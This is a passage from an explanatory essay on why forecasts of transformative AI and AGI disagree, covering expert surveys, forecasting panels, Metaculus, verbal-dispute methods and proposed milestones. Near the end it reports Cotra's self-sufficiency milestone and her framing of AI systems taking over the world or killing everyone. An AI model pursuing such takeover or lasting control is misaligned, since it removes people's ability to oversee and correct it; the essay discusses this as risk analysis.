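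Both questions included instructions to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Accounts of the survey tend to leave out the second instruction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That requirement would make a much later date easy to understand, but the questions were only about feasibility.

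The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116, 69 years later. Each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. People usually call these dates medians, although they come from the averaged curves and not from the middle respondent's answers.

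The gap is much smaller at lower probabilities. The forecasts gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation the same chance by 2037. Measured from 2023, full automation was between three and a half and four times as far away as HLMI at both the 10% and 50% levels, so the gap in years is larger for later dates. Changing the definition would have moved the date by ten years for a funder such as Karnofsky, who wanted to know whether the chance had reached 10%, and by about 70 years for someone planning around the 50% date.

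### Why meaning cannot explain the whole gap

Read literally, the two definitions describe nearly the same event. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task in a surgeon's job, so it is hard to see how surgery could remain beyond them for decades. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, or very shortly afterwards. Yet respondents forecast that full automation would arrive much later than HLMI.

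Respondents were assigned to questions at random, so the gap very likely comes from the questions rather than from one group happening to be more optimistic. But the questions differed in more than their definitions. Grace and colleagues say that they do not know what accounts for the gap, and they point to two other differences. Only the HLMI group read an instruction to assume that human scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption". The other group, before answering, forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated and forecast that too.

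The series of occupations could easily affect the answers. Someone who has just named the job they think will be hardest to automate, and estimated when that will happen, can hardly give an earlier date for all jobs. A person who reads "every task" without first doing this may think of the kinds of task that AI researchers work on and never consider the hardest cases. To measure this effect, the organisers could ask about the same occupations before the HLMI question.

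Respondents may also have understood the definitions differently from how Grace and colleagues wrote them. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggested that respondents might expect people to bar machines from taking over at least one job completely. The instruction about feasibility rules this out, but respondents may not have kept it in mind. Others might think that an occupation involves more than its separate tasks, for example taking responsibility for how they fit together. In either case, the gap would come partly from how respondents interpreted the definitions. The organisers had tested their questions by asking people to think aloud while answering, so careless drafting is not an obvious explanation.

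AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, proposes combining the answers to the two questions into a single forecast. Its author thought this would greatly change how people understand the results, and was moderately confident that it would be an improvement. Combining the answers makes sense if the respondents were all forecasting one event and the two wordings pushed their answers in opposite directions. But if they had two events in mind, the combined date wouldn't be a forecast of either one.

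### Asking for a year or for a probability

The survey also contains a purer example of framing, because the wording of the definition stayed the same. Half of the respondents were given fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half were given fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the probability that the event would have happened by then. A perfectly consistent forecaster would describe the same curve of probability over time either way.

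For HLMI, respondents who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, in about 2040, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, in about 2057. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The published figure of 2047 combines the two groups. Two published timelines could therefore differ by a decade or more even if they use the same definition.

Grace and colleagues estimated the date a third way, by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, and extending that rate into the future. The median projection reached human level in 19 years. This is close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI when asked directly and far from the 93 years for full automation, though human level in one research area is easier to reach than either.

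### The gap over four surveys

AI Impacts has run its survey four times with nearly identical questions. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, reports a 50% date of 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2098 for full automation.

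| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap between the HLMI date and the date for full automation has never been less than half a century, so it is not a fluke of one sample. But its size has varied. Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the date for full automation moved 28 years later, so a reader who saw only one of them would have misjudged how the other had changed. Both dates have since moved earlier.

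Portfolio adds some cautions about the latest figures. Only 10% of the researchers who were contacted replied. The organisers think people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the sample was drawn from. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

### The same panel, a lower bar

None of these surveys used the term "transformative AI" in its questions. The closest evidence on the dispute over that term comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly collects forecasts from superforecasters and from AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's round from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

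The panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10.

Adding these up gives a 70% chance that AI will have at least the impact of electricity by 2040, and a 35% chance that it will have at least the impact of agriculture. The first threshold is roughly what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone meant by transformative AI, and the second is roughly what Karnofsky meant. The superforecasters' figures are similar, at about 66% and 32%. Moving from the first definition to the second therefore about halves the probability, even with the same people, month and target year.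 The panellists also spread their probability over all the levels in a single answer, so their answers could not contradict each other, as those of the two groups in the AI Impacts survey seem to. However, the levels are loose analogies, and two panellists could disagree about what would match the impact of electricity.

In the same round, the panel forecast AGI under a demanding definition. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. A footnote to the same article describes the threshold differently, as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

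The experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Both dates are conditional. The question asked first for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI exists, and then for the year in which this would happen if it did. The median answer to the first part was 80%. To find the overall chance by a given year, one multiplies:

P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

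By the same method, the experts' other figures imply an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. If that chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057. These results are approximate because multiplying a panel's medians does not give an exact overall median, but they suggest that quoting "2050" without the condition makes the panel's 50% date seem about seven years too early.

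Requiring panellists to agree adds another condition. A forecaster might expect a system to meet every criterion by 2040 but doubt that most experts would say it had. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute revised an earlier report after critics objected to its presentation. The average expert had estimated what share of panellists would say that a given scenario had come about, but the report presented this figure as the probability of the scenario itself.

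A comparison with the AI Impacts survey shows that the difference between two forecasts is a poor measure of how much their definitions matter. The panel's definition of AGI leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost five times as much as a person, whereas HLMI covers every task and must be cheaper than human labour. HLMI is the harder target in those respects, so the definitions alone would suggest a later date for it. Yet the AI researchers forecast HLMI for 2042, while the panel forecast AGI for 2050 or later, even though it answered 16 months after they did. The panel's 90th-percentile requirement may explain some of this, but differences between the two groups of forecasters probably explain more.

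### Forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus lets anyone submit a forecast and publishes a running median. The questions differ in the kind of event they ask about:

- For "weak" and "strong" AGI, a system has to reach set thresholds of ability, which in some cases include robotics. Sarma and colleagues report that such forecasts had shortened from 50 years to about five years from 2025, which would be around 2030.
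- Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) had a median of February 2039 in November 2025.
- For faster growth, the world's real output has to exceed 130% of its highest level in any previous year. This is growth of 30% in a year, the top of Cotra's range, and a rebound from a slump would not count unless it also beat the old peak by that much. The median was October 2050.

The dates fall in the order one would expect if machines first acquire the abilities, then change the world, and finally affect the output figures. However, the 20 years between the first date and the last can't be attributed to the change of definition alone, because forecasters choose which questions to answer. Only 156 had answered the one about transformative AI. People who care about economic growth may be more sceptical about AI than those who follow tests of machine ability.

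The figures also differ in how recently they were updated. In a July 2025 copy of the page, the Metaculus median for transformative AI was June 2037, so it moved 20 months later in about four months, while the number of forecasters rose by one. The figure for world output was the same in both copies and may have been out of date.

In another forecast on the page, the median time between AGI and the first year in which world output is 25% above its previous peak was about four years. If AGI arrived around 2030, growth of 25% would come around 2034, yet the median date for growth of 30% was 2050. A careful forecaster could believe both, but the two medians more likely came from different people thinking about different kinds of AGI.

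The uncertainty within each question is also larger than most of the gaps between the questions' medians. In November 2025, the middle half of the forecasts for transformative AI ran from February 2030 to May 2058, and about 10% of the probability fell after 2100. The median for 30% growth lies well inside that middle half.

### What each added clause costs

Adding a condition to a definition can't make it more likely to be met. If a system must be able to do nearly all jobs and also be cheap, the chance of both is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first.

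Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* for an Open Philanthropy contest. They used Open Philanthropy's definition of AGI, which they summarised as something like AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks "at human cost or less". They stressed that this excludes a lot, including a superhuman AGI that is expensive to run and a cheap one with uneven abilities.

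They then broke the event down into steps they considered necessary, covering software, hardware, and social and political conditions. They estimated each step's probability of success by 2043, given that the earlier steps had succeeded, and multiplied the results to get 0.4%. Multiplying many probabilities can give a small result even when each step is more likely than not. For example, ten steps with a 58% chance each give about 0.4%.

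The main objection is that people find such conditional probabilities very hard to estimate and tend to set them too low. If the first several steps have succeeded, AI has already advanced much faster than the forecaster expected, and whatever caused that, such as more investment or help from AI itself, should make the remaining steps more likely too. Small corrections to each step have a large effect on the total. If each of the ten steps had a 90% chance, the result would be 35%. A step that looks necessary may also turn out to be avoidable. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did say that their probabilities were conditional, so the objection is to their judgement rather than their arithmetic.

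Comparison with the AI Impacts survey suggests that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's strict definition explains only part of their low figure. HLMI is at least as strict about ability and cost, and the researchers surveyed in the same year gave it a 50% chance by 2047. They gave even full automation of labour a 10% chance by 2037, 25 times the probability that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave their own event by 2043. Some of the difference arises because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders counted social and political obstacles, whereas the survey asked about feasibility and its HLMI question also assumed that science would continue without serious disruption. Most of it must come from different expectations about the technology or from their method of multiplying probabilities.

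In a more modest example, a single forecaster changed only the definition. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance by 2034. It also gives a 50% chance that AI would actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years later. Adding the two medians gives roughly 2044, although medians do not add exactly. The forecast therefore moves about a decade later when the definition switches from what AI could do to what it does, even though the threshold drops from 90% of jobs to half.

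Adding a condition about economic growth to the definition can shift a forecast even more. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, economists predicted that AI would far exceed its present abilities by 2030, but they expected US output, total factor productivity and labour force participation to stay close to their historical trends. An economist with these views could, without contradiction, accept a short timeline under a definition based on ability and reject one under a definition based on productivity.

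The growth rate a definition requires can also change the forecast. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from an institute at Anthropic, models an extreme scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Output then grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The paper describes these effects as transformative, but 15% growth is below the 20–30% in Cotra's definition. A forecaster who was certain of this scenario could therefore give a date of 2030 or no date yet, depending on the definition.

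### When the forecasters or the year change

We can judge whether these gaps are large by comparing them with how far forecasts move when the definition stays the same and something else changes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters, roughly speaking junior AI professionals, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 put the 50% point twelve years later. But surveys that use the same label may define it differently. *Forecasting AI Progress (2022)*, which reports a survey from 2019, expanded HLMI as "human-level machine intelligence" for its main sample and required machines to outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, which is easier than outperforming human workers at all of them.

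In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to American adults and to the staff of Anthropic, which did the research in-house. By 2030, 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery. That gap is wider than the expert panel's gap between the electricity and agriculture bars, and a better definition probably wouldn't remove it. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030. This second comparison needs more care, because the same wording covers different events when a programmer and a nurse each forecast the automation of their own job.

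A loose definition can put the arrival date of AGI in the past. In an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, which Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports, 22.3% thought that AGI already existed. The poll defined it as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. This definition doesn't require a system to cover every occupation or meet a cost limit, so a respondent could reasonably count existing systems. The 22.3% is only 23 people, and their answer doesn't show that they disagree with the expert panel about what today's AI can do.

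Forecasts also age quickly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that several prominent forecasters had become much more alarmed by November 2026, partly because of evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Kokotajlo now expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, in 2027. All the survey dates above are older than this, but his forecast cannot simply replace them, because an intelligence explosion is a different event from HLMI and he is one of the most worried people in the field. His date is 15 years earlier than the AI Impacts date of 2042, and we can't tell how much of that gap comes from the definition, the forecaster or the two years of progress between the forecasts.

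## How can a disagreement about words be told from a disagreement about the future?

When two forecasters give different dates for transformative AI, one way to find out why is to have them restate their forecasts without the term. If they then agree about what will happen and when, they differed only about what the term means. If they still disagree, the restated forecasts show what they disagree about. Often they will find that they differ about both the term and the future.

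A dispute about AGI shows why the two are worth telling apart. At the end of 2025, the commentator Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had just released, was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, because she thought the model could not yet do some useful things that people do, such as managing a profitable vending machine. But she did not consider this the most interesting dispute, because she finds the term vague. Ball might have agreed with her about the vending machine, in which case they disagreed only about whether to call the model AGI, not about what it could do.

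### Barring the word

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from the parties' disagreement about what a term means. His opening example, from William James, is a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. Everyone agrees where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so they have nothing left to argue about once they separate the two meanings.

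A dispute over whether TAI will arrive by 2035 can be factual or verbal, depending on who is having it. Two people who both use Cotra's growth threshold can disagree about the future. If one of them disagrees with somebody who uses a lower threshold, the reason might be only that they mean different things by "TAI".

The obvious remedy is to ask both parties for a definition, but people are often unable to define words that they use without difficulty. Chalmers's "method of elimination" doesn't require them to. Applied to a dispute about whether TAI will arrive by 2035, it has three steps:

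1. Bar the term "transformative AI", along with any synonyms.
2. Look for a statement in the remaining vocabulary that the parties disagree about, where this disagreement is part of the original one. An example might be "By 2035, AI will be able to do most office jobs for less than people cost".
3. If there is such a statement, the dispute is at least partly about the world, and the parties can argue about the statement instead. If there isn't, the dispute is verbal.

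The second step needs a test of relevance, because two forecasters may disagree about many things unrelated to TAI. Chalmers suggests asking whether reasonable parties who settled the new question, whichever way it came out, would then agree about the original one. If they would, the new question was part of their dispute. For example, a disagreement about the future price of computer chips counts only if resolving it would lead the forecasters to agree about TAI.

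Sometimes the new statement contains another ambiguous term, and the parties have to repeat the procedure. "Able to do" is probably one such term, since Gruetzemacher's survey and Davidson's report treated it so differently.

When each side has a definition, Chalmers recommends a shortcut he calls the subscript gambit. The parties stop using "TAI" and introduce TAI₁ for AI that can do most paid work and TAI₂ for AI that makes the world economy grow ten times faster. Each side then forecasts both. They may still disagree about which one is *really* transformative AI, but Chalmers argues that once they agree on everything else about the two, that question is only about how some community uses a word. Answering it would tell them nothing more about AI.

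The method may fail in one case, when a word is so basic that people cannot express a real disagreement without it. If a language's only moral word were "good", barring it might leave speakers unable to state a moral dispute that was still real. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English. "Transformative AI" is not one of them, because everyone who has defined it has used other words.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Taboo Your Words* (2008), familiar to readers of the online forum LessWrong, describes a similar technique. The post is named after a party game in which players must get a partner to guess a word without saying it or several related words. In the post, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it doesn't. When neither may use the word "sound", Albert says that the tree causes vibrations in the air and Barry says that nobody has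 an experience of hearing it; both statements can be true.

Yudkowsky also pointed out the opposite error, in which a shared word hides a disagreement. He guessed that if a group of futurists were asked whether there would be "Artificial Intelligence in thirty years", at least half would say yes and congratulate one another on their consensus. If they had to describe what they expected without using the term, they might discover that they expected very different things. Forecasters with matching forecasts should therefore check that they mean the same thing. Suppose one gives a 40% chance that AI will be able to do most jobs by 2035, and another gives a 40% chance that AI will have multiplied economic growth by ten by then. Suppose the second also thinks that the growth requires the ability to do most jobs, and that this ability, if it arrives by 2035, has only a 50% chance of producing the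 growth by then. The second forecaster must then put the chance of the ability at 80%, twice as high as the first does.

It isn't always clear which word to bar. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Albert expects Socrates to die after drinking hemlock and Barry doesn't, but they may not notice that they disagree because both call Socrates "human". A reader replied that the problem might be the word "hemlock", which can mean a poisonous herb or a coniferous tree that makes a harmless tea. Another reader, Normal_Anomaly, suggested that Albert and Barry design an experiment in enough detail for a third person to carry it out without asking questions. They would probably notice the problem when they wrote down how to prepare the drink. Forecasters can do much the same by drafting resolution criteria together, even if they don't intend to bet.

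### Arguing about what the word should mean

People sometimes argue about a word even though they know others use it differently, because they want everyone to use it their way. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call this a metalinguistic negotiation. The speakers mean different things by the word, so their statements may not contradict each other, but they still disagree about how best to use it. For example, they may negotiate how to make a vague term precise.

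Suppose Ana and Ben both expect AI to raise world economic growth from 3% to 6% a year by 2040, and they agree about all its other effects. Ana would call this transformative, and Ben wouldn't. Ana wants governments to prepare for a change of this size, and she thinks they will only if experts describe it in strong terms. Ben worries that if "transformative AI" covers 6% growth, researchers will drift away from the extreme scenarios Karnofsky coined the term for. Their forecasts are identical, but they disagree about what deserves money and attention. Dafoe weighed the same considerations when he chose a definition of medium breadth.

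One can distinguish a negotiation over a term from a misunderstanding of it by telling the parties how most people in the field use it. Someone who had misunderstood the term will accept that usage. But if Ben learns that most researchers use the term as Ana does, he will reply that they should use it differently.

This dispute would count as verbal under Chalmers's method. He sets aside any remaining disagreement that matters to the original question only because it affects what a word should mean, such as whether astronomers should define "planet" in the way most useful to science. But he doesn't think all verbal disputes are pointless. Whether an act counts as "torture" or "terrorism" can seriously affect how people respond to it, because those words carry strong associations. "Transformative" is a milder word, but it now appears in the name of a large grantmaking programme, so its definition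 could affect who gets funded.

Ana and Ben would still do better to drop the word "transformative" for a while and ask directly whether finance ministries should prepare for 6% growth, and whether such work would take people away from studying more extreme outcomes. They can look for evidence on both questions, but learning more about the word won't help them answer either. They would have to return to the word only if they needed to name something together, such as a conference or a fund.

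Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that negotiating over the meaning of a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Two researchers with the same priorities might argue over the wording of "TAI" just because their questionnaire has room for only one definition, and two people with opposed priorities can argue about funding without ever using the term. So we can't tell what else people disagree about just from the fact that they are negotiating over a word.

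### Capability, deployment and transformation

In debates about timelines, a common ambiguity is which stage in AI's spread a forecast refers to. Sarma and colleagues, in their review of AGI forecasting for RAND, distinguish three:

- **A capability exists.** Some AI system has it for the first time, probably inside the company that developed the system.
- **The capability is deployed.** Widely used products or working practices include it, but it has not yet had broad effects on society.
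- **Society begins to be transformed.** AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or the balance of power between countries, on a significant scale.

Computer scientists usually forecast the arrival of a capability, and economists usually forecast its effects. A researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because a technology can take years to affect the economy. Productivity in American manufacturing, for example, took another two to four decades to rise after factories adopted electricity. AI might spread faster, because companies can distribute software over the internet almost instantly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sufficiently capable AI might also help remove the obstacles to its own deployment.

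However, two people can disagree even when their forecasts are compatible. The researcher may believe that AI will upend the job market within two years of matching human abilities. She would then expect major effects by 2032, 13 years before the economist does. Readers can't learn this from the published forecasts. Someone would have to ask both forecasters about all three stages.

The distinction matters to people who have to act on forecasts. In 2024 war games, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Someone responsible for cyberattack safeguards may need to act when a dangerous capability first exists, even if few people have access to it, whereas someone planning retraining for workers can wait to see how jobs change.

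Naming a stage does not remove all the vagueness. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to establish when a broad capability first exists, because laboratory tests are better at demonstrating narrow skills. They also give no figure for effects on "a significant scale". The stages do not explain every puzzling gap between forecasts. In the AI Impacts surveys, for example, the forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labour are more than half a century apart, even though both questions asked only what would be feasible.

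### Splitting a disagreement into its parts

Asking about the stages separately also lets us estimate how much of a disagreement was about words. Suppose X gives a 70% chance of TAI by 2035 and Y gives 15%, a gap of 55 percentage points. X uses "TAI" to mean that AI will be able to do most paid work, while Y uses it to mean that AI will have caused explosive economic growth.

An interviewer asks each of them two questions without using the term. How likely is it that AI will be able to do most paid work by 2035? And if it can, how likely is explosive growth by the same date? X answers 70% and 60%, and Y answers 50% and 30%. If explosive growth requires the capability, the overall chance of growth is the product of the two answers:

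P(growth) = P(capability) × P(growth, if capability)

For X this is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and for Y it is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

| Event by 2035 | X | Y | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do most paid work | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Explosive growth, if AI can do most paid work | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Explosive growth | 42% | 15% | 27 points |

X and Y now have a gap of 20 points about capability and one of 27 points about growth, instead of a single gap of 55. These two gaps should not be added together, because the disagreement about capability is also part of the disagreement about growth. How much of the original gap was verbal depends on whose meaning they both adopt. If they adopt X's, 20 points remain, so the other 35, almost two thirds of the gap, came from using the word differently. If they adopt Y's, 27 points remain, so 28, about half, came from the word. In either case, the points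 that remain are a disagreement about the future.

On these figures, X would move Y's forecast closer to their own by arguing about how firms adopt technology than by arguing about progress in machine learning. If Y accepted X's 70% for capability but kept the 30% chance that growth would follow, Y's forecast of growth would rise from 15% to 21%. If Y kept the 50% for capability but accepted X's 60% chance that growth would follow, the forecast would rise to 30%.

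The calculation assumes that growth requires the capability. But AI that could do only scientific research, and not most paid work, might also set off explosive growth. If Y gave growth a 10% chance without the capability, the 50% chance that the capability is absent would add 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and Y's answers would imply 20% rather than 15%. That would contradict Y's original forecast, so Y would need to revise either the forecast or one of the answers.

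Real forecasters will often give inconsistent answers, because how a question is asked can change the answer. Multiplying two estimates is less risky than multiplying the long chain in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's paper, but it still helps to ask for the overall chance of growth directly and compare it with the product. If the two figures differ, the forecaster can consider which one they trust more.

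### What remains when the definitions are fixed

Sarma and colleagues conclude that ambiguous definitions drive "some, but not all" of the disagreement about AGI. They write that substantial disagreement remains even among people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data.

The "some, but not all" conclusion is a judgement about the existing literature, not an experimental result. Three large language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) did most of the drafting, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. The researchers found that the drafts sometimes cited papers that did not exist, conflated distinct concepts or overstated the certainty of a source's claims. They checked every reference against the originals, but the conclusion should still carry less weight than a direct measurement would.

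Forecasters' answers to a question that leaves little room for interpretation provide better evidence. In a 2025 round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are a short official list of mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. One quarter of the experts gave a likelihood of 81%, and another quarter gave 30%. This 51-point gap is nearly as large as the one between X and Y before they clarified their terms. Some ambiguity remains, since a mathematician might solve a problem with AI's help and people could disagree about who deserved the credit, but this could hardly explain most of the gap.

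Long discussion may not close the gap either. According to Sarma and colleagues, superforecasters and subject experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament still disagreed substantially about AI's risks after months of structured deliberation. People who debate for months have plenty of time to notice that they are using a word differently, so their remaining differences are probably mostly about the world. They disagreed about how dangerous AI is, though, and people could agree on a date for TAI and still disagree about that.

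Stipulating part of the future can also isolate a disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, economists and other groups predicted what would happen to the economy, both overall and in a common scenario of rapid AI progress. The scenario question resembles the interviewer's question to X and Y about growth if the capability exists. If two participants accept the scenario for the sake of argument but still predict different growth rates, they disagree about economics, whatever they think about the speed of AI progress. The economists' overall forecasts combined rapid AI progress with ordinary growth, which suggests that this kind of disagreement matters. The scenario still needs careful wording, because two people can read the same description and picture AI systems of different ability.

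Sarma and colleagues sort the remaining disagreements into three "cruxes", which are questions whose answers would change a person's forecast.

The capability crux is whether developers can reach AGI by giving existing kinds of AI more computing power and data, or whether they need a fundamentally new approach. X and Y might be 20 points apart because they disagree about this. According to Sarma and colleagues, the most informative evidence would be whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle genuinely new kinds of task. Better scores on familiar tests would not settle the disagreement, because both sides expect them.

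The diffusion crux, how quickly AGI would change the economy, is harder to resolve because both sides can explain the same observations. In a trial by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools from early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Research on the Danish labour market found minimal effects up to early 2024. People who expect slow diffusion can cite these results. Those who expect fast diffusion can reply that electricity also took decades to show up in productivity figures, and that we can't learn much from either result about AI able to overcome the obstacles to its own use. The second reply has become stronger as AI has improved, because both studies concern much weaker systems than today's. It also implies that X and Y could define all their terms perfectly and still be unable to settle their dispute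 before the more capable systems arrive.

The debate over AI takeoff is about how quickly AI will improve once it reaches human level at key mental tasks. The word "takeoff" causes confusion because people define its speed differently. Nick Bostrom uses the time between human-level and superintelligent AI. He calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Paul Christiano uses economic growth, and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year.

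Suppose that AI gradually raises world economic growth to 19% a year, enough to double output in four years, and that a laboratory then takes a human-level system to superintelligence in two days. This takeoff is fast by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's. Two people who both expected exactly these events could still argue about whether takeoff will be slow. A forecaster who has replaced "TAI" with a question about takeoff may therefore have to apply Chalmers's method again, this time to the word "takeoff".

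### Narrower milestones

Some researchers avoid the umbrella term by forecasting a more specific event, such as the automation of AI research. Sarma and colleagues describe this milestone as AI that can do all or nearly all AI research and development. It is narrower than Karnofsky's PASTA, which covers all of science and technology. It is also closer to what many people concerned about takeoff want to know, because AI that improves AI could set off rapid progress inside a laboratory well before economic growth figures changed.

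Sarma and colleagues suggest two related events that should make planners reconsider any assumption that AGI is far away: AI completing weeks-long software engineering projects without human help, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The software milestone is easier to check, because an evaluator can set a project and see whether the system finishes it. The evaluator would still have to decide which projects count and how often the system must succeed.

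"Half of AI research" could mean half of the work researchers did before automation or half of the work they do now. Suppose programming takes up half of researchers' time at a company, and AI takes over all of it. AI has then automated half of their former work. But the researchers now spend all their time on the other half, so someone who looks only at their current work may conclude that AI has automated none of it. Davidson avoided a similar problem by fixing the value of each task at its 2020 level, and a milestone for AI research would need a baseline too.

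Even with a baseline, automation does not guarantee faster progress. If new discoveries are becoming harder to make, companies may need more and more automation just to maintain their current pace. Outsiders would also have trouble verifying the figure, because AI companies hold the best data and their staff have incentives to emphasise how much AI contributes.

Another proposed milestone is Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project use in their forecasting model. It means AI that matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and adapting to new situations. The definition specifies the best professionals rather than typical ones, so a broadly competent but mediocre system doesn't qualify. But "virtually all" leaves open how many tasks the AI can fail, and a forecaster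 who tolerates a few failures may give a much earlier date than one who doesn't.

Cotra thinks that people stop paying attention when they read phrases such as "virtually all" and "cognitive tasks", and that they interpret these phrases in very different ways. In Planned Obsolescence she proposes an easier milestone to picture, a "completely self-sufficient AI population". This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

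Such a population would have to repair its power supply and buildings. It might at first multiply by making its software more efficient, but eventually it would need to mine quartz, manufacture chips and build new data centres. Over longer periods it would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and adapt to its own pollution, which would require new science. At the start of 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. She expected many people who say we already have AGI to find this forecast absurd. She saw that as an advantage of the milestone, because it reveals a disagreement that the word "AGI" hides.

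Cotra chose self-sufficiency as the milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. AI systems that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would also destroy themselves, so self-sufficiency is closely connected to the risk of human extinction. It is less closely connected to takeover in general, because AI might gain lasting control while people still did essential physical work for it. Cotra warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

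The milestone combines capability with deployment. AI that could run every power station and chip factory would not qualify if people still ran them and there were too few robots to take over in time. Cotra regards this as an advantage. She expects companies in the AI supply chain to automate their work as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Anyone who expects a longer delay disagrees with her about the future. But a forecaster may also give a later date because they doubt that AI will have the necessary abilities, so it would still help to ask about ability and deployment separately, as with X and Y.

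Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the research and robots do much of the physical work, while a few people still perform some tasks. Observers might then disagree about whether those people were replaceable. Nobody could settle the question by removing all the humans, so the milestone, like Cotra's earlier growth threshold, depends on something nobody can observe. Investigators could run partial tests, such as seeing how long a chip factory and its power supply kept working without human staff. To score forecasts from such tests, they would first have to agree on how long the factory must run and which outside supplies it may receive.

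## When is a working definition enough?

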